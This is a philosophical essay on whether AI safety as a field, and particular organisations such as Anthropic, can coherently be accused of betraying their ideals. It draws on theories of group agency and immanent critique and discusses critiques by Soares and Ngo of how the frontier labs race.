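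List uses the example of a three-judge court to show how far a group's view can depart from its members' views. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if he did the act, the contract forbade it and the contract was valid. Each judge accepts two of these points and rejects a different one, so all three think the defendant isn't liable. But two of the three judges accept each point. If the court derives its verdict from those majorities, it will find the defendant liable, against the opinion of every judge. An organisation may therefore be consistent when some of its members aren't, or inconsistent when they all are, so a critic has to examine the organisation's decisions as well as its members' decisions.

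### Five candidates in AI safety

A company passes the test most easily. Anthropic has stated beliefs about the danger in its own name. According to Nolan, it warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It has officers who can bind it to contracts, and it changes its plans as its circumstances change. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. He was inferring a lasting priority from a pattern in the company's choices, as one might with a colleague.

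Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and they don't all agree. Vendrov (2026), who had a junior job there in 2022 and 2023, describes the present company in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* as having "many silos and secrets". These make the company's reasons hard to discover, but they don't stop it from being an agent. On Pettit's account, members must play their parts and let others play theirs, however poorly they understand the organisation. They may even do so unwillingly, like people who take a job because they need the wage.

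The grantmaker Open Philanthropy also clearly meets List's conditions, because it works out what it believes and directs its grants accordingly. When Carlsmith joined in 2019, it was setting up a team to investigate and document the "key beliefs" behind its choice of causes. In his essay on leaving for Anthropic, he wrote that he spoke only for himself, not for either organisation. That disclaimer would be pointless if the organisations had no views apart from those of their staff.

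The Center for AI Safety, a research institute, can also answer for what it says. It led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which has more than 1,000 signatories according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If the institute took part in the conduct it condemns, a critic could accuse it of inconsistency. Constantin reports that the signatories include both Beff Jezos, a figurehead of effective accelerationism, a movement that favors faster AI development, and people who want to halt the race to superintelligence. Like the strangers on the beach, the signatories joined in a single act and need not agree about anything else. Jezos and Tegmark want opposite things, but that doesn't show that the signatories as a group contradict themselves.

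The effective altruism community is harder to classify. Its members share the aim of doing the most good, and many of them read the same forum and rely on the same funders. Yet they have no procedure for deciding whether effective altruism approves of Anthropic, and no spokesperson who could settle it. Organisations within the movement have boards, but a board can commit only its own organisation. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, thought that any talk of what a group believes was shorthand for what most of its members believe. List rejects this for companies and states, but he concedes that Quinton may be right about the industrial working class. "Effective altruists support Anthropic" looks like the same kind of shorthand, a claim that can be true of most effective altruists without being the position of a group agent.

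The field as a whole fails more clearly, since it also contains competing companies and the people who protest outside their offices. It couldn't hold a straw vote, because nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Its members do share a purpose if we describe it loosely, as preventing severe harm from AI. But Fraser requires a common project substantial enough for each member to take part in it intentionally, and campaigners for a ban don't think they are contributing to the same project as the labs.

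AI safety might still be a group agent without anyone having meant it to be. *Group Agency*, an overview of the debate that shares its title with List and Pettit's book, notes that they allow some group agents to form without a joint intention. A beehive, similarly, pursues food and safety though no bee has a plan for the hive. Pettit doubts that human beings could form an agent in this way, because even people who don't want the group to succeed must know that they are helping to sustain it by playing the part it requires of them. No one has assigned the protesters and the labs parts in a common organisation, so they have no such parts to play knowingly.

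A critic could accept all this and still treat the field's contradictions as evidence about its members. If people tend to absorb the norms of the groups they belong to, a contradictory field will contain contradictory people. Fraser replies that such criticism is not really social any more, and that the panel shows how a group can be incoherent even when none of its members are. The first reply would worry a critic of capitalism more than a critic of AI safety. A few dozen people founded the frontier labs and provided their early funding, and a critic who could show that most of them had acted against their own beliefs might not mind being unable to accuse everyone else. But because of the second reply, the critic would still have to examine those people one by one.

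The field can bear some responsibility even if it is not an agent. Fraser allows that walkers who erode a mountain path can be collectively responsible for the damage without forming an agent. Michael O'Connor has replied to her that immanent critique can target a practice, so it doesn't need an agent.

### Soares's charge against Anthropic

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Soares posted *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* under the name So8res. The post criticises a single company, so Fraser's objection to criticising social systems doesn't apply. Soares argues from the leaders' own premises that they have a duty to change the circumstances that seem to force them to race.

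One of his examples is a September interview in which the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic, a claim Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he claimed that the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high".

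An evasive answer doesn't contradict anything, and a prospectus can warn without inconsistency that AI *could* be catastrophic while the chief executive thinks the chance fairly low. The interview supports Soares in another way. If Amodei believes his company has to race only because others do, he has strong reason to tell a television audience how dangerous the race is, since public alarm is one of the few things that might end it. Playing down the danger makes sense for a company that wants to keep racing.

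Soares also has to connect what the leaders believe with what the company believes, and Pettit's account of a group's voice helps him do so. On this account, an authorised spokesperson who states a company's view makes it the company's own, provided that the staff go along with it, rather than reporting an opinion the company already had. Remarks that Amodei makes as a private person don't have this effect, and his personal estimate of the danger may never have become Anthropic's. The prospectus is more plausibly a statement by the company, so critics who want to hold Anthropic to its word should start there.

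The most disputable step in the argument is the claim that the builders have this duty. Builders who say they race only because others do are committed to preferring a world in which nobody races, and so to having some reason to bring it about. But Soares says that they must do "everything in [their] power", and it isn't obvious that Anthropic has ever accepted such a demanding standard. To the extent that it hasn't, his criticism is external, though it may still be correct.

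Nolan reported the company's reply to its critics nine days later, though it wasn't addressed to Soares by name. Besides describing a "race to the top", the spokesperson said that Anthropic remained "true to our vision" of AI that prioritises safety and human beings, and that it wants to maximise the benefits for humanity. In saying so, the spokesperson accepted that the company has a vision and can be true or false to it. The spokesperson didn't argue that some employees care about safety while others care about growth. That would have sounded absurd from a company, though it is a respectable defence of a field.

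The reply asserts consistency without evidence. Amodei had offered some in October, when he answered complaints from Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin had cited $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei listed measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of its model Mythos, and support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. He conceded the company had handled some matters badly, but said its strategy works much better if it stays at the frontier. Mowshowitz agrees these measures were costly, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them.

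Amodei's list is good evidence that the company cares about safety and will make sacrifices for it, but weaker evidence that the company is consistent. Soares complains that Anthropic does too little to change the circumstances that it says compel it to build AI, and only its work on legislation, among the measures listed, clearly bears on that complaint. Amodei can fairly point out that he argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when AI regulation was unpopular, but Calvin can point to the draft bill.

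Calvin's list also included the unilateral pause commitments, which Anthropic dropped in the third version of its responsible scaling policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Pettit's work on commitment helps in assessing that defence. A person who fails to act on a stated intention has two common excuses: "I was mistaken about what I intended" and "I changed my mind". An organisation can't use the first, because its authorised statement creates the intention. It can use the second unless it pledged not to change its mind. Amodei's defence is a version of the second excuse, so it works only if the earlier policy was a statement of intent and not a pledge. The policy had already gone through two versions, so readers had some reason to expect a third.

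Fraser's caveat about competing ends gives Anthropic a further defence. John would not be incoherent if he damaged one of his aims for the sake of another, and Anthropic professes two aims, safety and the benefits of AI. It could say that it accepts some danger in return for cures and prosperity. Its conduct would then be coherent, but the defence would be awkward for a company that claims to put safety at the centre.

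### When an agent does contradict itself

Suppose that Soares is right and Anthropic's conduct clashes with its ideals. Fraser has a second argument, which applies to agents as well as to social systems, that this alone doesn't show what the company ought to do. She imagines endorsing, for no reason, the rule "never wear matching socks", and then noticing that her socks match. She has no reason to take them off. At most she has a reason not to combine the rule with the socks, and she can satisfy it by dropping the rule. In her notation, where ◊ means "it is permissible that" and S is a standard:

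> ¬◊(Endorse S ∧ ¬Satisfy S)

It doesn't follow from this that someone who endorses S ought to satisfy S, unless they ought to endorse S.

Some philosophers try to supply the missing reason by appealing to norms that are part of an activity, as trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess. Fraser borrows a reply from the philosopher David Enoch, who points out that such norms have authority only over people with a reason to take part in the activity. Someone with no more reason to play chess than to play "shmess", in which the aim is to get checkmated, does nothing wrong by trying to lose at chess. So even if being consistent is part of being an agent, a critic still has to say why the agent should care about being consistent.

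The ideal of preventing a catastrophe differs from the rule about socks because almost everyone has reason to accept it. A critic of Anthropic can therefore say that the company should change its conduct and keep its ideal. But the critic is then relying on the premise that human extinction is bad, which doesn't depend on anything Anthropic has professed. A strict immanent critic may not use that premise, but Soares can, since he has no stake in the tradition of immanent critique.

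### Agency by degrees

So far the test has sorted groups into agents and non-agents, but List places agents on a spectrum. Even a thermostat meets his three conditions, since it registers the actual temperature, has a target and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Companies and human beings are far more complex. Fraser also allows for degrees when she says that a critic's target must be an agent or at least agent-like. Someone might then argue that the effective altruism community, or even AI safety, is enough of an agent to be somewhat at fault for contradicting its ideals.

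The thermostat example suggests that being an agent isn't enough to be open to the charge of contradiction. If an electrician wires a thermostat so badly that it switches on the heating and the air conditioning together, it is broken, but nobody would accuse it of betraying its ideals. The charge requires something that can understand what it has professed and correct itself. List also requires more than agency before he holds a group responsible. The group must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, have access to the information it needs, and control its own choices. A company with a board, a safety policy and a legal department can do all this, but a movement mostly can't, however much its members agree.

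These capacities can nonetheless vary by question within the same group. Anthropic can decide whether to release a model, and that decision commits the whole company. It has no comparable procedure for deciding how likely extinction is, and its employees disagree about it. A critic has good grounds for comparing the company's release decisions with its published policy, but weaker grounds for comparing them with an estimate that one of its leaders gave in an interview.

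The degree can also change. Trade unions and political parties often began as loose movements and later acquired rules, officers and programmes. If the organisations in AI safety formed a federation that could adopt positions and expel members, it could contradict itself in a way that the present field can't. An uncomfortable consequence of Fraser's view is that people who want to avoid the charge have a reason to stay disorganised. List finds a similar problem with companies, and suggests that the law should license powerful organisations only if their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. Governments could impose such a condition on a frontier lab, but not on a network that anyone can join by caring about the subject.

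## The view that critique is aimed at a practice and not at its believers

Staying disorganised protects a movement only from critics who need an agent to accuse. The tradition behind immanent critique has mostly aimed at what people do together, and people can share a practice without having officers, votes or membership rules. Stahl gives the example of a friend who is late. Complaining about the lateness is ordinary criticism of a person if the friend's own decisions are its only cause, but it is social critique if the lateness belongs to a custom of not arriving at the promised time or has some other social cause. The critic then faults the custom, which can persist even if many individuals are punctual.

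*Practice Theory as a Tool for Critical Social Theory* (Haslanger, 2023) describes social practices as patterns of learned behaviour that people need not perform intentionally or by following rules. Its main example is food. People learn from their culture which edible things count as food, farmers and markets supply those things, palates adjust, and the supply then makes the original classification look natural. The practice that matters in AI safety is building frontier AI so that careful people lead. A few founders are its most visible participants, but others sustain it by funding the labs or working for them. The practice could reinforce itself similarly if people who learn safety research at a lab come to think such research requires one.

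### Hegel's unity and Marx's divisions

Hegel brought the idea of immanent critique into the study of society. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* he examined established practices of justifying beliefs, and argued that a critic who judges such a practice by her own standard gives the people who use it no reason to care. But each practice already contains a standard for judging itself, so the critic can check whether the practice meets it. If it fails and people change it, the standard changes too, and they can test the new practice against the new standard. Hegel called this process "experience".

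Stahl points out that Hegel had to assume a practice has an inner unity, because its history can only show progress in justification if a single thing is developing. A field in which some people build labs and others protest against them has no obvious unity, so the heterogeneity objection would be a problem for a strict Hegelian.

Marx dropped the assumption. On Stahl's reading, he saw practices as divided by the opposing interests, norms and self-conceptions of different groups, so he would have expected participants to disagree. One group usually passes off its own view as an impartial description of the whole practice. The critic should therefore ask whether the practice contains unresolved contradictions, and not take any group's account of it on trust.

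Marx also wanted critics to explain contradictions. He complained that "vulgar criticism" finds them everywhere and stops there, like the people who once dismissed the Trinity because one is not three. A true critic, he thought, would show how the human mind came to produce the dogma. Many complaints about AI safety are vulgar in this sense, because they only set a founder's warning beside his company's spending. Zarkesh came closer to an explanation by pointing out that Anthropic's need to justify racing gives it an incentive to distrust its competitors. Marx believed that social structures regularly produce false beliefs. Stahl (2023), in *Beyond the nonideal*, quotes Marx's comparison with the eye, in which ordinary physical processes invert the image on the retina.

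This realism limited Marx's critique. According to Stahl, Marx could show that a contradictory practice had to be overcome somehow, but not which change the practice's own norms demanded. He relied on the working class to know what would be better, and Stahl observes that no such unified agent has ever existed. Without one, Marx's method, like internal critique, can't show whether a lab should stop building AI or stop warning about it.

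Theodor Adorno, of the first generation of the Frankfurt School, agreed with Marx that contradictions structure society and with Hegel that society contains rational standards by which to criticise it. For Adorno, the most important of these standards was the promise that people can be autonomous. Modern society depends on people who think of themselves as autonomous, but its organisation prevents them from being so. The standard therefore lies in the kind of person society forms, and the critic finds it through what such people experience. A safety researcher would be in a comparable position if a lab hired her for her independent judgement and she then found that competition left no room for it. Stahl doubts that this is still immanent critique, because Adorno doesn't explain why such people's frustrated expectations should count as justified demands within the practice.

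### Standards in shared understandings

Critics who give up Hegel's unity still have to say where they find their standard. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer finds it in a community's shared understanding of morality. He regards social criticism as a continuation of everyday complaints. Because norms serve to justify power, they always make institutions look better than they are, and critics can use that flattering picture against the people it was meant to serve. Much of the criticism of Anthropic works this way, judging the company by its own claim to be careful.

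Stahl calls Walzer's approach hermeneutic, because the critic reinterprets ideals that people already hold. He objects that a critic who must stay connected to the shared morality can't set out to overturn it, so any radical change would be unintended. Walzer's approach also needs a single foundation that everyone accepts, which few modern practices have. People will dispute what their accepted ideals are, and Walzer tends to settle such disputes in favour of the dominant interpretation, so he drifts towards defending convention.

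Requiring a single foundation raises the heterogeneity objection again. Nearly everyone in AI safety wants to prevent a catastrophe, but the factions disagree about whether that goal permits building frontier AI. A critic who adopted the dominant interpretation would first have to find out which faction dominates. One disappointed effective altruist complained that the labs and their supporters have most of the money and influence. If so, a critic using Walzer's method could end up endorsing them.

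Procyshyn (2026), in *Titus Stahl, Immanent Critique*, a review of the book in which Stahl develops these arguments, finds it uncharitable to treat Walzer as a failed immanent critic, since Walzer describes his own work as a form of internal criticism. Stahl's objections still stand, because internal critics also need to know whose ideals they are applying. But Procyshyn's complaint also applies beyond Walzer. If someone ascribes a commitment to people who never affirmed it and then finds that they fail to honour it, the most likely mistake is in the ascription. Critics who charge the whole of AI safety with betraying an ideal risk making this mistake.

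Professed ideals can also disappear. Jürgen Habermas wrote that bourgeois ideals had "gone into retirement", so immanent critics had no values to appeal to. Stahl replies in *Habermas and the Project of Immanent Critique* that this is a problem only for critics who take their standards from what people consciously believe. If a lab stopped talking about safety, Walzer would have no professed ideal to reinterpret, but a critic who studied what its staff do might still find a norm in their practice.

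### The problem a practice is meant to solve

The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi looks for standards in forms of life, her term for bundles of social practices. In *Towards an immanent critique of forms of life* (2015), she treats them as attempts to solve problems that arise at a particular time in history. As Fraser summarises the theory, each practice comes with a tacit idea of what would count as an adequate solution, so a critic can ask whether the practice succeeds on its own terms.

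The builders claim to solve the problem that somebody careless may otherwise lead. Their solution succeeds if the world ends up in less danger than it would have been without them. Campaigners for a halt don't take part in this practice, so their opposition has no bearing on whether it achieves its purpose. This is how Jaeggi's approach avoids the heterogeneity objection.

The boundary between internal and external critique isn't always clear. Krüger, in *Symposium zu Rahel Jaeggi*, doubts that critics of pluralistic societies can separate the two standpoints in practice. Adler worked at OpenAI and Zarkesh at Anthropic before they criticised the labs, and it would be hard to say whether either is an internal or an external critic.

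Jaeggi also allows the critic to fault the ideal. According to Susen (2022), in *Between Forms of Life and Immanent Criticism*, she measures the norm and reality against each other and expects that both will have to change. If careful labs don't make the world safer, perhaps they weren't careful enough, or perhaps the ideal was wrong and careful people should never have tried to lead. She expects to find several contradictions at once and refuses to treat one as the main contradiction and the others as its side effects.

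Susen objects that it is far from obvious how to define success and failure. An investor may think a lab succeeds if it grows, a builder will say it succeeds if it lowers the risk, and a campaigner may deny that any lab can succeed while the race continues. Whether critics find a contradiction therefore depends on how they describe the practice. If the practice is "building frontier AI so that careful people lead", a more reckless race counts as failure, but if it is "making money from AI", the same race may count as success, and there is no contradiction to find. Critics need evidence that their description is the right one.

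### The authority participants grant one another

In his own theory, Stahl explains what such evidence would look like, beginning with Ludwig Wittgenstein's puzzle about what it is to follow a rule. Past behaviour can't settle which rule people are following, because any series of actions fits indefinitely many rules. Suppose people who fear AI have founded several labs. Their conduct fits the rule "safety-minded people should be at the frontier", but it also fits "safety-minded people should be at the frontier until there are five careful labs" and "found a company whenever investors will fund one". Asking the founders doesn't settle it either, since they would state their rule in general words such as "careful", and the use of those words depends on further rules. The founders can't rely on what feels right, because a rule that permitted whatever felt right would exclude nothing.

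Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, Stahl concludes that norms exist in the authority people grant one another:

> A community has a norm N if each member accepts that any of the others may criticise or sanction them for breaking N.

The members don't have to be able to say what the norm N requires. But they must also be disposed to judge one another's criticisms, and to reject those that show no concern for N. Unlike Walzer, Stahl doesn't require a single set of norms or a consistent self-understanding. A practice may contain contradictory commitments, and the critic can reveal them by watching how people react to one another.

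On this theory, a critic of the labs should look at which complaints the labs feel obliged to answer. Amodei answered Calvin's complaints with his list of costly safety measures, and didn't say that Anthropic's caution was none of Calvin's business. This suggests that some builders and some of their critics recognise each other's authority to judge whether a lab is careful, even though they disagree about whether it should exist. But a wish for good publicity would also explain his reply. Evidence from inside the labs would be better, such as whether employees who delay a release on safety grounds are later promoted or lose influence.

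Such evidence might be a problem for the theory as well as for the labs. Stahl imagines a community that professes gender equality while its members tolerate and even approve of bad behaviour towards women. He accepts that this community has an immanent norm of discrimination and that its members have a reason to endorse it openly, though a very weak one that moral reasons outweigh. By the same logic, a lab that preached caution and rewarded haste would have a weak reason to start preaching haste. Fraser replies that Stahl has brought back the moral reasons that immanent critics hoped to do without, and has reduced their method to an "easily overruled sidekick" of ordinary moral argument. Her criticism seems right, because Stahl's theory can help establish which norms govern the labs but can't show that those norms are good.

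### How the norm of building could defeat itself

The most likely candidate for a self-undermining norm in this practice is "safety-minded people should be at the frontier". However, read literally, it doesn't fit Fraser's definition, under which adopting such a norm leads to violations of it. If safety-minded people adopt this norm and found three labs, more of them will be at the frontier, as the norm requires, but they may defeat their purpose in adopting it.

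A definition in *Beyond the nonideal* suits the case better, because it involves two norms. Stahl says that a social contradiction exists when a norm N₁ tells people how to behave and also commits them to further norms N₂, and when they become less able to satisfy N₂ the better they conform to N₁. He thinks Marx saw liberal capitalism this way. People learn to value freedom of choice and to pursue it through contracts and voluntary exchange, but once everybody does so, the resulting social structures deprive most of them of that freedom. For the labs, N₁ is the norm of being at the frontier, and N₂ could be that developers should take as long as they need to make AI safe. The contradiction would then arise in five steps:

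1. Safety-minded people accept N₁ and distrust the labs that currently lead.
2. Some of them start a lab, which reaches the frontier and adds a competitor.
3. The other labs respond by spending less time on precautions, and the new lab has to keep up with them.
4. With fewer precautions, a catastrophe becomes more likely.
5. The haste gives other safety-minded people a reason to distrust the leading labs, and the sequence begins again.

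Little of this follows from logic alone. N₁ implies that people who trust none of the existing labs have a reason to start another, but only the historical record can show whether they acted for that reason. Whether a new lab adds a competitor is also an empirical question, because the founders might otherwise have strengthened an existing lab, or another company might have taken their place. The effect on precautions is the most disputed link, since Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top" in which competition strengthens precautions. Losing a few months could be decisive if the technical problem is hard but soluble, but matter little if it is easy or insoluble.

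The answer may also depend on how many labs there are. Suppose that *n* labs have an average level of care *c* on a scale from 0 to 100. A new lab with care *k* joins them, and the added competition costs every lab *d* points. The new average is (*nc* + *k*)/(*n* + 1) − *d*, which is higher than before only if

> (*k* − *c*)/(*n* + 1) > *d*

If existing labs average 50, the newcomer scores 80 and the added competition lowers the average by 4 points, the net effect of a fifth lab is to raise the average by 2 points, while a tenth lowers it by 1. The norm could have been sound when there were few labs and have become self-defeating since. The calculation assumes that a tenth competitor adds as much pressure as a fifth, which may well be false. An average may also be the wrong measure. If the least careful lab determines whether a catastrophe happens, a careful newcomer does no good merely by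 joining, and does harm by adding pressure, unless the careless lab learns from it.

Stahl's definition excludes much of the evidence that critics often cite. The trouble has to grow as people follow N₁ *better*, so a lab's broken promises don't help establish a contradiction of this kind. They show only that its leaders should have kept their word. The critic has to find harm that results when sincere and careful people follow the norm.

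If the critic finds it, the criticism is of a kind that Procyshyn singles out for praise in Stahl's book, in which people hold the right convictions but act on them through the wrong institutions. Stahl says a replacement must be free of the old contradiction and must let people understand why the old practice seemed justified. One candidate is the norm that safety-minded people should try to create conditions in which nobody has to race. It would explain why founding a lab looked reasonable to people who saw no way to restrain the others. This norm is close to the duty that Soares wants to impose on the builders, and Amodei's plan for slowing development has a similar aim. But Amodei also thinks that Anthropic's strategy works much better if the company stays at the frontier. If he is right, the new norm may lead people back to the old one.

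### O'Connor's reply to Fraser

Even a complete causal account wouldn't answer Fraser's objection that only agents do wrong by being incoherent. Michael O'Connor, in *The Mechanics of Critique*, an article in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, replies that immanent critics shouldn't model their verdicts on the rationality of agents. In his view, critique gets its force from the practical interests of people living in a particular social system. He says the critic describes some part of social life in terms that already carry a judgement, rather than applying principles to facts. If the terms are apt, they change how people see the system in a way that connects the diagnosis with action.

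Coxon used language of this kind when he accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Whether "gambling" is apt depends on how large the risk is, who stands to gain, and whether the people exposed to the risk had any say, not on whether anyone has been inconsistent. Those who accept the description have a reason to want the gamble to stop, because their own lives are at stake.

O'Connor's reply lets the critic target a social system again and explain why its contradictions matter to the people in it, both of which Fraser's argument seemed to rule out. The reply works better for AI than for capitalism, where owners and workers may want opposite things. An engineer at a lab, an investor and a protester all have an interest in staying alive, whatever they have professed and whether or not they belong to a group agent.

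But they also have other interests, and these conflict, as Carlsmith acknowledged about his shares in Anthropic. A critic who says that survival should outweigh the value of those shares is ranking one interest above another, and Fraser could ask what justifies that ranking. She raises a similar difficulty for critics who say that contradictions are bad because they make societies unstable, since those critics rely on the principle that societies ought to be stable. Ranking survival above share prices is easy to defend, but the defence would hold in any society and doesn't depend on the history of AI labs. The appeal to interests is therefore better at explaining why the critique might move people than why they would be right to be moved. It also has little force for people who think the risk is tiny, because they want to survive as much as Coxon does but see no conflict between that and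 the labs' work.

Fraser thinks that immanent critics would do best to keep diagnosing practical contradictions without claiming to know where the method gets its authority. She regards this as a considerable retreat for the tradition. Critics of the labs lose almost nothing by it, because the builders already want to reduce the danger. If the diagnosis is correct, the builders' method is failing, and they need no theory of critique to see why that matters.

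### A failed practice without hypocrites

Stahl relies at one point on the modest, non-moral rule that people ought not to pursue their projects with strategies that cannot succeed. The rule applies to individual participants, who are certainly agents. But a practice can defeat its purpose even when each participant has chosen sensibly.

In a hypothetical case, two groups, X and Y, care only about lowering the risk of catastrophe. Each must decide whether to build a lab without knowing what the other will do. The invented figures below give the risk for each combination of choices, assuming that a single lab with no careful rival to check it is the most dangerous arrangement.

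| | Y builds | Y abstains |
|---|---|---|
| X builds | 20% | 25% |
| X abstains | 25% | 10% |

If Y is going to build, X lowers the risk from 25% to 20% by building too, but if Y is going to abstain, X should abstain. On these figures, X should build whenever it thinks Y is more than 75% likely to build, and the same goes for Y. Both may therefore build for honest and sensible reasons, and the risk will be 20% when it could have been 10% if both had abstained. Neither gains by building if the other abstains, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. They need a way to assure each other that they will abstain, which greater sincerity wouldn't provide.

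A critique of the practice avoids the heterogeneity objection because it doesn't require that the people who warned about AI are the people who built it. For the same reason, it doesn't show that anyone was a hypocrite. Fraser makes the same distinction when she says that the immanent critic of meritocracy uncovers a practical contradiction, not hypocrisy. This would disappoint many of those who accuse AI safety of betraying its ideals. They believe that the founders used their warnings as marketing, or knew better and went ahead, and they would have to prove that from what particular founders said and did.

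Aiming the critique at the practice of building labs also narrows its target. Campaigners who have always opposed the labs take no part in that practice, so its failure wouldn't be the failure of AI safety as a whole.

Accepting the diagnosis could still change a builder's position. A founder who believes that one more careful lab will increase the danger can't start one for the sake of safety without contradicting himself. But if a founder honestly rejects the argument, his actions still fit his beliefs, even though he may be wrong about the race.

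## The view that a community answers for what it supports and tolerates

A founder who is honestly wrong about the race may have colleagues, funders and friends who suspect the mistake but keep quiet. Richard Ngo believes this happened throughout AI safety. He worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI. In August 2026 he published *What just happened?*, the fullest case an insider has made for holding the community to account. He criticises the leaders of the labs and also the people around them who kept giving them the benefit of the doubt.

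### Ngo's case against the community

Ngo's central concept is "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. It differs from the usual failure, in which people try to change the world and have little effect. Campaigners can cause it indirectly by giving other people ideas, as Ngo thinks early warnings about AI did when they inspired people to found labs. A group can also work against its own goal directly, perhaps because its members would lose their standing if the problem went away.

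By his account, AI safety set out to advance alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, faster than capabilities research, which makes those systems more powerful. He thinks the plan failed at two levels. Individuals could justify almost any project by imagining a future in which it helped, and they tended to pick the future that suited them.

One popular justification was that using up an "overhang" early might make later progress more gradual. An overhang is a stock of unused potential, such as computing power that nobody has yet applied to AI, and a late breakthrough could exploit all of it at once. Ngo complains that people applied this reasoning to whichever input they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other input would hold progress back. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed bottleneck is always the input that no safety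 researcher has yet found a reason to speed up.

Others in the group could have challenged such reasoning but rarely did. Ngo blames a norm of charity, which led people to treat every dispute as an honest mistake, and an extreme fear of publicly criticising the powerful. Many people may have privately doubted Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, but they never openly established who was reasoning in bad faith. The boundary between the two kinds of research gradually eroded, until alignment researchers were helping to develop the techniques behind ChatGPT.

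Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He recently reread an early post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise the labs and saw that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also recalls hearing Altman argue, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress would reduce the hardware overhang. He stopped believing this was Altman's real motive only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware.

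Silence is most harmful when outsiders mistake it for approval. Paul Christiano's writings did much to turn the field towards practical work on existing kinds of AI, and he then joined OpenAI. Ngo could find no public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Readers who admired Christiano's thinking took his presence as evidence that OpenAI's strategy was sound, without knowing whether he would have spoken up if he disagreed. Ngo adds that he himself and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better.

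He is confident only that people who tend to produce the opposite of their goals can't be trusted with great power, and that neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable. He thinks nobody can reliably work out whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world, and he doesn't think alignment researchers are less ethical than other elites. He wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what happened, rather than a tribunal, and to let the answers guide whom they work for, fund and associate with.

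### Replies from the people concerned

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, treated the essay as a possible reason to change his career. He agreed that he would have made many of the same choices in Christiano's place, but he doubted that those choices had made things worse. He pointed out that today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and that they roughly write out their reasoning in readable text. Ngo replied that most of this was luck and that he couldn't evaluate the alternatives reliably.

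Marks also considered whether to publicly dissociate himself from the label "AI safety". Recruiters for an AI company might tell candidates that by joining they would indirectly support research like his, even if he thought the jobs were harmful. He decided not to, because he has a policy of writing about subjects he knows and not denouncing or cheering for groups. He wants readers to take his words at face value. The policy is sensible for one researcher, but if everyone adopted it, nobody would criticise powerful groups.

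Another commenter, from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, accepted much of the history but said it did not describe their own reasoning. The commenter had told colleagues at the time that some of the colleagues' arguments were obviously bad. Ngo also withdrew an accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how AI improves with scale. Readers had pointed out that OpenAI withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed its release. Ngo also records that Christiano told him he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, although a recent book lists Christiano among those who favoured it.

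Defenders of the overhang argument thought Ngo had misread it. They had always accepted that faster work now would bring powerful AI sooner. They claimed that AI would then pass through each level of ability more slowly, because less hardware would be available, leaving more time to study nearly dangerous systems. On this reading the argument is coherent, but it fails if early successes attract enough investment to make the hardware available sooner too.

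*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* criticizes the concept of pessimization, arguing that ordinary mistakes explain most of what Ngo describes and that examining their causes directly is more useful than giving them a special name. Ngo has conceded that being unable to specify the concept's mechanisms would count significantly against it.

A commenter on *What just happened?* made a more precise objection about the baseline, using a hypothetical case in which researchers have solved 30% of the alignment problem when AI reaches some level of power. They might have solved 50% if everyone in AI safety had refused to work on capabilities, but only 10% if AI safety had never existed. The community would then have fallen well short of what it could have done, but it would not have produced the opposite of its goal. These figures are invented, but the commenter thought the real ones would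 probably fall in the same order. Ngo answered that his main complaint was about the amount of rationalisation and the failure to call it out. The objection doesn't undermine that complaint, but the charge of pessimization depends on comparing these outcomes, which he says nobody can do reliably.

### The eroded mountain path

Fraser argues that a community can be responsible for something without being an agent. She is responding to people who say we must treat society as an agent if we want to blame it for climate change. She imagines a remote mountain that many people enjoy climbing. The climbers seldom interact and hardly coordinate, so they don't form an agent, but together they have worn away the paths. Each climber's effect is negligible, so none is individually responsible for the erosion, but Fraser holds that they are collectively responsible.

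She doesn't say when they would deserve blame, but changing the example suggests some conditions. The members of a responsible group must have contributed to the damage, so someone who has never climbed the mountain has no share in it. They must also have been able to know about it. The climbers would have an excuse if their footsteps had slowly widened a fault deep in the rock that none of them could detect. And they must have been reasonably able to stay away, which they could hardly have done if the path were the only way to a hospital. Their reasons for climbing matter too, since those who climbed for pleasure owe more towards the repairs than a rescuer who went up to fetch an injured stranger.

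Applied to AI safety, these conditions give a rough test:

> A loose community is to blame for an outcome to the extent that its members contributed to it, could have known they were doing so, and could together have withheld their contributions. Those who benefited have the greatest duty to help put it right.

The word "together" matters because the usual excuse is that one person's refusal would have changed nothing. Suppose a lab can succeed only if at least 60 of the 100 specialists in a field are willing to work for it, and 80 are willing. Each of the 80 can truthfully say, "The lab would have managed without me." But if 21 of them had refused, it would have failed. Those 21 can act together only if they know who else has doubts, so norms that keep doubts private do a lot of harm.

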